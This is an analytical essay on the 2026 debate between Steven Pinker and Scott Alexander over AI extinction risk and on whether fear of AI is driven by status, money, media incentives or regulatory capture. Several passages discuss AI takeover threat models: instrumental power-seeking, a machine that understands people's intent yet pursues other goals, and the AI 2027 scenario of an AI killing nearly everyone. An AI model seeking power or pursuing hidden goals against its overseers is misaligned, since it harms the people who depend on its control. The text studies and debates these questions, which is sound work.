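Pinker's doubts about AI doom don't depend on that guess. In 2018 he criticized two scenarios. In the first, machines attack humanity out of a will to power, which he thinks confuses intelligence with dominance. Evolution combined the two in humans, but a designed intelligence need not have both. In the second, a machine destroys people as a side effect of pursuing a goal they gave it. Pinker objects that this requires humans clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. It also requires a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

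In a statement published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he also criticised how the pessimists reason. He called their discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". He accused them of a "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a few assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. This is a criticism of their method, and long chains of reasoning do go wrong easily, whether or not the person building them enjoys the conclusion.

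The pessimists mainly complain that Pinker attacks a scenario they don't rely on. One reader quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, objected to his picture of a tool that develops "an alpha-male lust for domination". Under instrumental convergence, a system would seek power without any such lust, because power is useful for nearly any goal. This objection works against the first half of Pinker's case but less well against the second, because engineers might still notice power-seeking in testing and correct it. Whether they could depends largely on how well tests on weaker systems predict what stronger ones will do. Pinker's point about stupidity is weaker, since a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue something else.

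The 2018 blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* replied to Pinker's psychological explanations of AI pessimism. It argued that there was "a careful and tempered case" for AI safety that put the risk low, acknowledged AI's potential benefits to humanity, and did not rely on cognitive biases. Making such a case would be a poor way to seem important, and it would justify only modest spending, which is what the post asked for.

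### The exchange of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. He offered a debate anywhere, at any time. In a second post that day he listed statements he said Pinker had written or passed on from others. Besides the remarks about men and unconventional lifestyles, they included claims that pessimists were paranoid, were insensitive to people worried about nearer harms, and deserved to be laughed out of the room.

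Pinker declined the debate in an open letter of 26 September. He compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground, and argued that debates before a voting audience reward zingers and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He apologised for any accidental offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and said he had never publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him "paranoid". He stood by the word "preposterous", which he said described the scenarios, not the people who believe them.

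The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Alexander had objected to remarks about pessimists as a group, some made by other people whom Pinker had boosted. Someone can spread such remarks without criticising Alexander by name. A claim that people fear AI because they are male is also plainly about the people, not the idea.

Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one so he could read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

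His letter then took up Pinker's four arguments, beginning with the one about intelligence. Pinker had written that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In Pinker's view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will eventually pass humans. He noted that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 example was a model that couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. GPT-4 could, and a later OpenAI model solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem about the flow of fluids. Alexander also pointed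 out that abilities rise together across generations of AI, so the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

Alexander's argument is stronger here. Pinker is right that minds are mechanisms and need evidence, but that is also true of human scientists, so it gives no reason to expect progress to stop at their level. Alexander's answer doesn't show that a system smarter than people would harm them.

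Pinker's long reply appeared in Quillette on 23 November. Its opening part takes its title, "Really? Really?", from Alexander and begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The reply's subtitle lists its topics as "intelligence, consciousness, altruism, rationality" and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

The exchange between Alexander and Pinker does not test the claim about importance. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judges both men's long pieces in the novelist's voice and finds much agreement, including that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. "Your only quarrel", Robbins tells them, is "over the nature of the machine". The satire awards points on what intelligence is, whether AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity protects people, and whether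 a machine can suffer, but not on why pessimists believe what they do. Pinker discussed his case on a podcast four days after the essay, and the summary in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) likewise listed questions about power, superintelligence and the source of extinction estimates.

In Robbins's account, Pinker comes closest to a psychological claim when he describes Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". This repeats his 2018 view that such numbers express confidence. If he is right, a sceptic's very low number is also a mood. The personal part of the quarrel was about sex, lifestyle and paranoia, and neither man's honour is evidence of whether a wish to be important inflates forecasts.

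### The pessimists' replies

The most natural reply is that believing in doom is miserable. Pinker's own essay supports this by citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones, which sounds more like giving up than finding historical meaning.

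But a painful belief can still give its holder a purpose. Nurses in a war may hate what they see every day and never feel so needed again. The survey and Zencey's remark are compatible if meaning comes only to people who think they have something to do. A safety researcher can feel both dread and purpose, while members of the public who merely hear that AI may kill them feel only the dread.

If people believe in doom because they want to be useful, their estimates of its probability should avoid both extremes. Suppose a researcher's work can cut the odds of disaster by a tenth. That lowers the probability by about 2.6 percentage points if it starts at 50%, by about 1.9 if it starts at 25%, and by only about 0.1 if it starts at 99% or 1%. A wish to be useful should therefore pull estimates towards the middle range, where Alexander's lie. It gives nobody a reason to be nearly certain of doom,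 as Yudkowsky is, although he might still take satisfaction in having seen the danger first. But people who are honestly unsure also give estimates in the middle, so critics can't infer a motive from the numbers alone.

Pessimists also say that the belief long hurt them socially, and in some places it still does. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with those who oppose data centres, the audience laughed. Coxon's resignation led to an interview with Anderson Cooper, and Marcus calls him "the media darling of the moment". But Marcus also reports that people spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes long threads on X meant to expose other people who warn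 about AI.

The status people gain by warning about AI depends on the audience and the date. A warning that draws laughter at a left-wing book talk can still win admiration among AI researchers in San Francisco. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the 2000s, when few people outside a small circle had heard of the idea, and Alexander says that the heads of AI companies gave their present warnings before they had companies. A wish for fame is a poor explanation of beliefs formed when the subject offered none, though approval within a small circle can also be a strong motive. A wish for fame better explains the beliefs of people who became worried only after the subject was getting television coverage.

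The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work helped make existential risk an academic subject, complained in 2013 that scholars had published far more on dung beetles than on human extinction. He suggested that the gloom of the topic kept them away. If studying extinction had been an easy route to prestige, more academics would presumably have done it. But in an empty field, a few newcomers can quickly become the leading authorities. And if gloom drives most scholars away, those who remain will be unusually willing to think about catastrophe. This selection effect could skew the field's opinions even if no one in it cared about prestige.

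Many pessimists say they would be delighted to be wrong. That is easy to say, and how they respond to good news is better evidence of whether they mean it. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, publicly changed their forecasts to dates several years later. Wennerberg reports that by November 2026 they again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A group that wanted only to live in the Last Days would have had little reason to announce a postponement. But these forecasts changed the date, and it would be stronger evidence if a pessimist lowered their probability of disaster itself and lost influence by doing so.

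The best reply is that optimists gain importance too. An engineer who expects to end disease and poverty has as large a place in history as one who expects to prevent extinction. Even a sceptic can earn a reputation for good sense. Robbins writes that the public watching Alexander and Pinker "sees a frightened man and a calm man", and people also respect calm. The historical meaning that Zencey describes comes from believing that AI will soon transform the world, which accelerationists believe as firmly as pessimists do. A wish for importance might therefore lead both groups to exaggerate how much AI will change and how soon, but it doesn't explain why pessimists expect the change to be fatal.

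## The claim that fear brings money and attention

Money is easier to trace than a feeling of importance, so critics who say that pessimists profit from fear should be able to show who pays whom, but they often don't say whom they are accusing. A researcher who lives on grants, a company that wants investors and a newspaper that wants readers could each gain from public fear of AI, but a reason to suspect one isn't a reason to suspect the others.

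### Safety researchers and their funders

Andreessen took the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined it in 1983 to explain laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The laws closed the bootleggers' legal competitors on those days. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet.

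Andreessen's example in the a16z essay is banking. After the 2008 crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which he says the big banks co-opted, and those banks are now much larger. He expects AI regulation to go the same way, and says this happens "even when the Baptists are right". So by his own account, the theory can predict who will profit from a law without showing whether the danger behind it is real.

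He then counts many safety researchers as bootleggers, because they "are paid to be doomers". This stretches Yandle's idea. Bootleggers profited from the ban itself, whereas safety researchers profit from worry about AI, and a law that worked might put some of them out of a job. But the suspicion is reasonable. An institute that studies AI catastrophe is unlikely to hire people who think there is nothing to study, or to declare its own work unnecessary. So it isn't surprising that most safety researchers are worried about AI. Hiring alone could produce this agreement even if every researcher were honest.

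Figures for the money involved are rough. Marcus, who has little patience with the pessimists, guesses that they have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars by now". The technology site Tom's Hardware put the capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion in 2025, an average of more than $1 billion a day. If money determined what people believed about AI, far more of it would push them towards optimism.

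That comparison is weaker evidence about individuals, who respond to their own salaries. A machine-learning researcher who stopped worrying could probably earn more by building AI, but a campaigner or a writer may not have that option. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the survey that Alexander cites, responds to the suspicion in its *FAQ* by saying that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please funders. This only partly reassures me. The money is presumably easy to find because some donors already care about AI risk, and a group with other interests might have had to look harder.

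### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, summarised his complaint as a failure to internalise the "civilizational stakes".

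Coxon expected people to treat warnings about AI as advertising. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote, adding that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. If companies were exaggerating the danger for profit, their staff should be calmer in private than in public, but Coxon reported the opposite.

*The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the news site Zeteo (2026), collected posts from several people in the industry who backed Coxon. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's planned share sale brought in billions. The question is fair, because nobody had offered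 Thomas that trade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives similar warnings, so employees who agreed with Coxon may not have risked much. Coxon did leave, although Alexander says only that this "likely" cost him millions.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", especially when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar flotations. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. The warnings didn't scare investors away, but it is much harder to tell whether they attracted any, because Anthropic's fast-growing sales could also have done so.

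### What AI companies might gain

Serazio argues that warnings of extinction make AI sound powerful. If AI can end civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks such warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", so his claim is about their effect rather than anyone's motives, and it could hold even if Coxon is entirely sincere.

The evidence that fear brings in money is thin. Marcus says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever pessimists raise the alarm. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. In both cases, investors may have been responding to something other than the warnings.

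Executives' public statements are more informative. If fear sold AI, the people with the most to sell should be spreading it, but many have done the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers need, told the New Yorker that year that he had never worried about the technology.

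Sam Altman of OpenAI fits the theory better. In February 2015, months before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a successful product on sale, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In September 2026 he joined the calls for a slowdown. Alarm may help a small laboratory attract donors and idealistic recruits, then become awkward once it has customers. But Altman's public statements are also compatible with his having changed his mind as the evidence changed.

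A different theory, popular on the left, is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already does. Lennard makes this case without guessing at what the executives believe. She points out that they spoke up just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms, and calls existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid those subjects. But the distraction would work only if hearing about extinction made people care less about other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments can't show how it affects the way journalists and legislators spend their time, which is scarcer than the public's capacity for worry, so Lennard's argument may still hold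 for them.

The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has gone further and set the terms of the whole debate. In his account, Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men who build things ordinary people can't understand, and its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Ball is accusing them of motivated belief, not lying, which is quite plausible of people whose colleagues and investors keep telling them they are geniuses. The accusation is less plausible as an explanation of where the fear came from, since Ball himself traces earlier warnings to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out more than a year before OpenAI existed.

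Critics on the right prefer a theory of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Rules can keep out competitors in this way. If every developer had to pass a safety audit costing $10 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up or a university group might have to give up.

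Whether a proposal works this way depends on whom it burdens. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. A limit on the most advanced systems would fall first on the signatories' own employers and give smaller rivals time to catch up, which is the opposite of what Sacks describes. But companies that all agree to slow down can all save money, and Andreessen lists "the formation of a cartel" among the things bootleggers want. The signatories say competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. That is a good reason for sincere people to want a common rule, though a cartel would give the same reason. Critics would learn more from the text of the rules that companies lobby for than from the companies' warnings.

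### Alexander's reply

In his essay of 15 October, Alexander calls the theories about advertising, distraction and capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence about outsiders is the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes futures in which people survive but lose control, so it is wrong to report the result as a 10% chance that everyone dies. In the previous year's survey, Grace and Sandkühler found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

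About 15% of the people contacted took that earlier survey, so worried researchers may be over-represented. But AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. It also means that many respondents were estimating something they had hardly considered, which makes the survey better evidence about their motives than about AI.

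The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, as in 2023. OpenAI was a few months old in 2016 and Anthropic did not exist, so their marketing can't explain an opinion that researchers already held. This is evidence against a reply Ball could make, that academics absorbed the fear from the industry.

The people Alexander cites are less independent than he suggests. He lists Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, among those who left AI companies and then warned about them. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had announced in September that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. He therefore no longer belongs on a list of outsiders, though this doesn't make him dishonest. Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in equity, is a better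 example.

The historical argument against the claim is stronger. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing strategy with Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. Amodei had no job in technology at the time, and Anthropic was founded eight years later. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent one. Alexander quotes the New Yorker's account, in which Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one senior executive did not see the warning as a way to help the business.

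So Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. That doesn't settle the matter, though Alexander treats it as if it does. An executive can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, sincerely fearing AI while still choosing a profitable moment to say so or asking for the safety rule that hurts competitors most. We can't infer from a belief he held in 2013 how Anthropic's lobbyists draft a bill in 2026.

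Alexander is more convincing about the drawbacks of a plot. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. A company that only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. Still, executives sometimes choose foolish strategies, and the success of Anthropic's share sale suggests that this one would have been less foolish than Alexander thinks.

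### What reaches readers

News organisations can distort the picture without anyone lying or being paid to frighten people. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues published an analysis of tests in which the website Upworthy had shown visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Across about 105,000 headlines, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. That is a relative increase, from 1% of readers to about 1.02%, so the effect on any one story is tiny. But over thousands of stories, an editor who keeps whichever headline wins will end up publishing more negative ones. The experiment wasn't about AI, and "negative" words included sad and angry ones as well as frightening ones. It also compared only headlines for the same story, so it can't show that editors prefer to cover pessimists.

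Zeteo's article is a clear example of the pressure. Its writers mock the researchers for speaking up so late and for staying in their jobs, but its headline is about nine experts "Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon".

The spread of Coxon's post shows that attention depends little on the quality of an argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, though he was far more senior than Coxon, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the spread partly to timing, since by September a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people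 keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

If the news over-represents frightened experts, a broad survey should find that most experts worry about other things. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. However, answers were so scattered that even the most common worry, malicious use, got only 11%. Another 4% named alignment and control, which pessimists would count as the same problem as existential risk. The sample has weaknesses too, since about 4% of the people invited gave usable responses.

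This result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and name something else as the greatest worry. That would be odd, though, since most people who thought they had a one-in-ten chance of dying in a catastrophe would not put misinformation first. Some of the researchers who answered 10% may therefore be less convinced than their answer implies.

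### The accusers' interests

Andreessen asks readers to discount people who are paid to worry, but his own firm has more money at stake than any safety institute. Johnston alleges that the firm also funds some of the political groups behind the backlash of September 2026. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X, then sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, to Andreessen's firm or to the White House.

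This is better evidence of shared interests than of coordination. Any big news story makes people on one side post more at the same time, and Johnston searched for accounts that were already making these attacks. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known links to the industry. He also takes a side in the dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the pessimists' message and deserve scepticism.

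People can doubt that AI will kill everyone without defending the companies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, including Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenarios are absurd, fears that helping the two companies grow may prove to be one of humanity's worst mistakes. Coxon expects much worse from AI than Pinker or Marcus does, but his opinion of Anthropic is similar to theirs.
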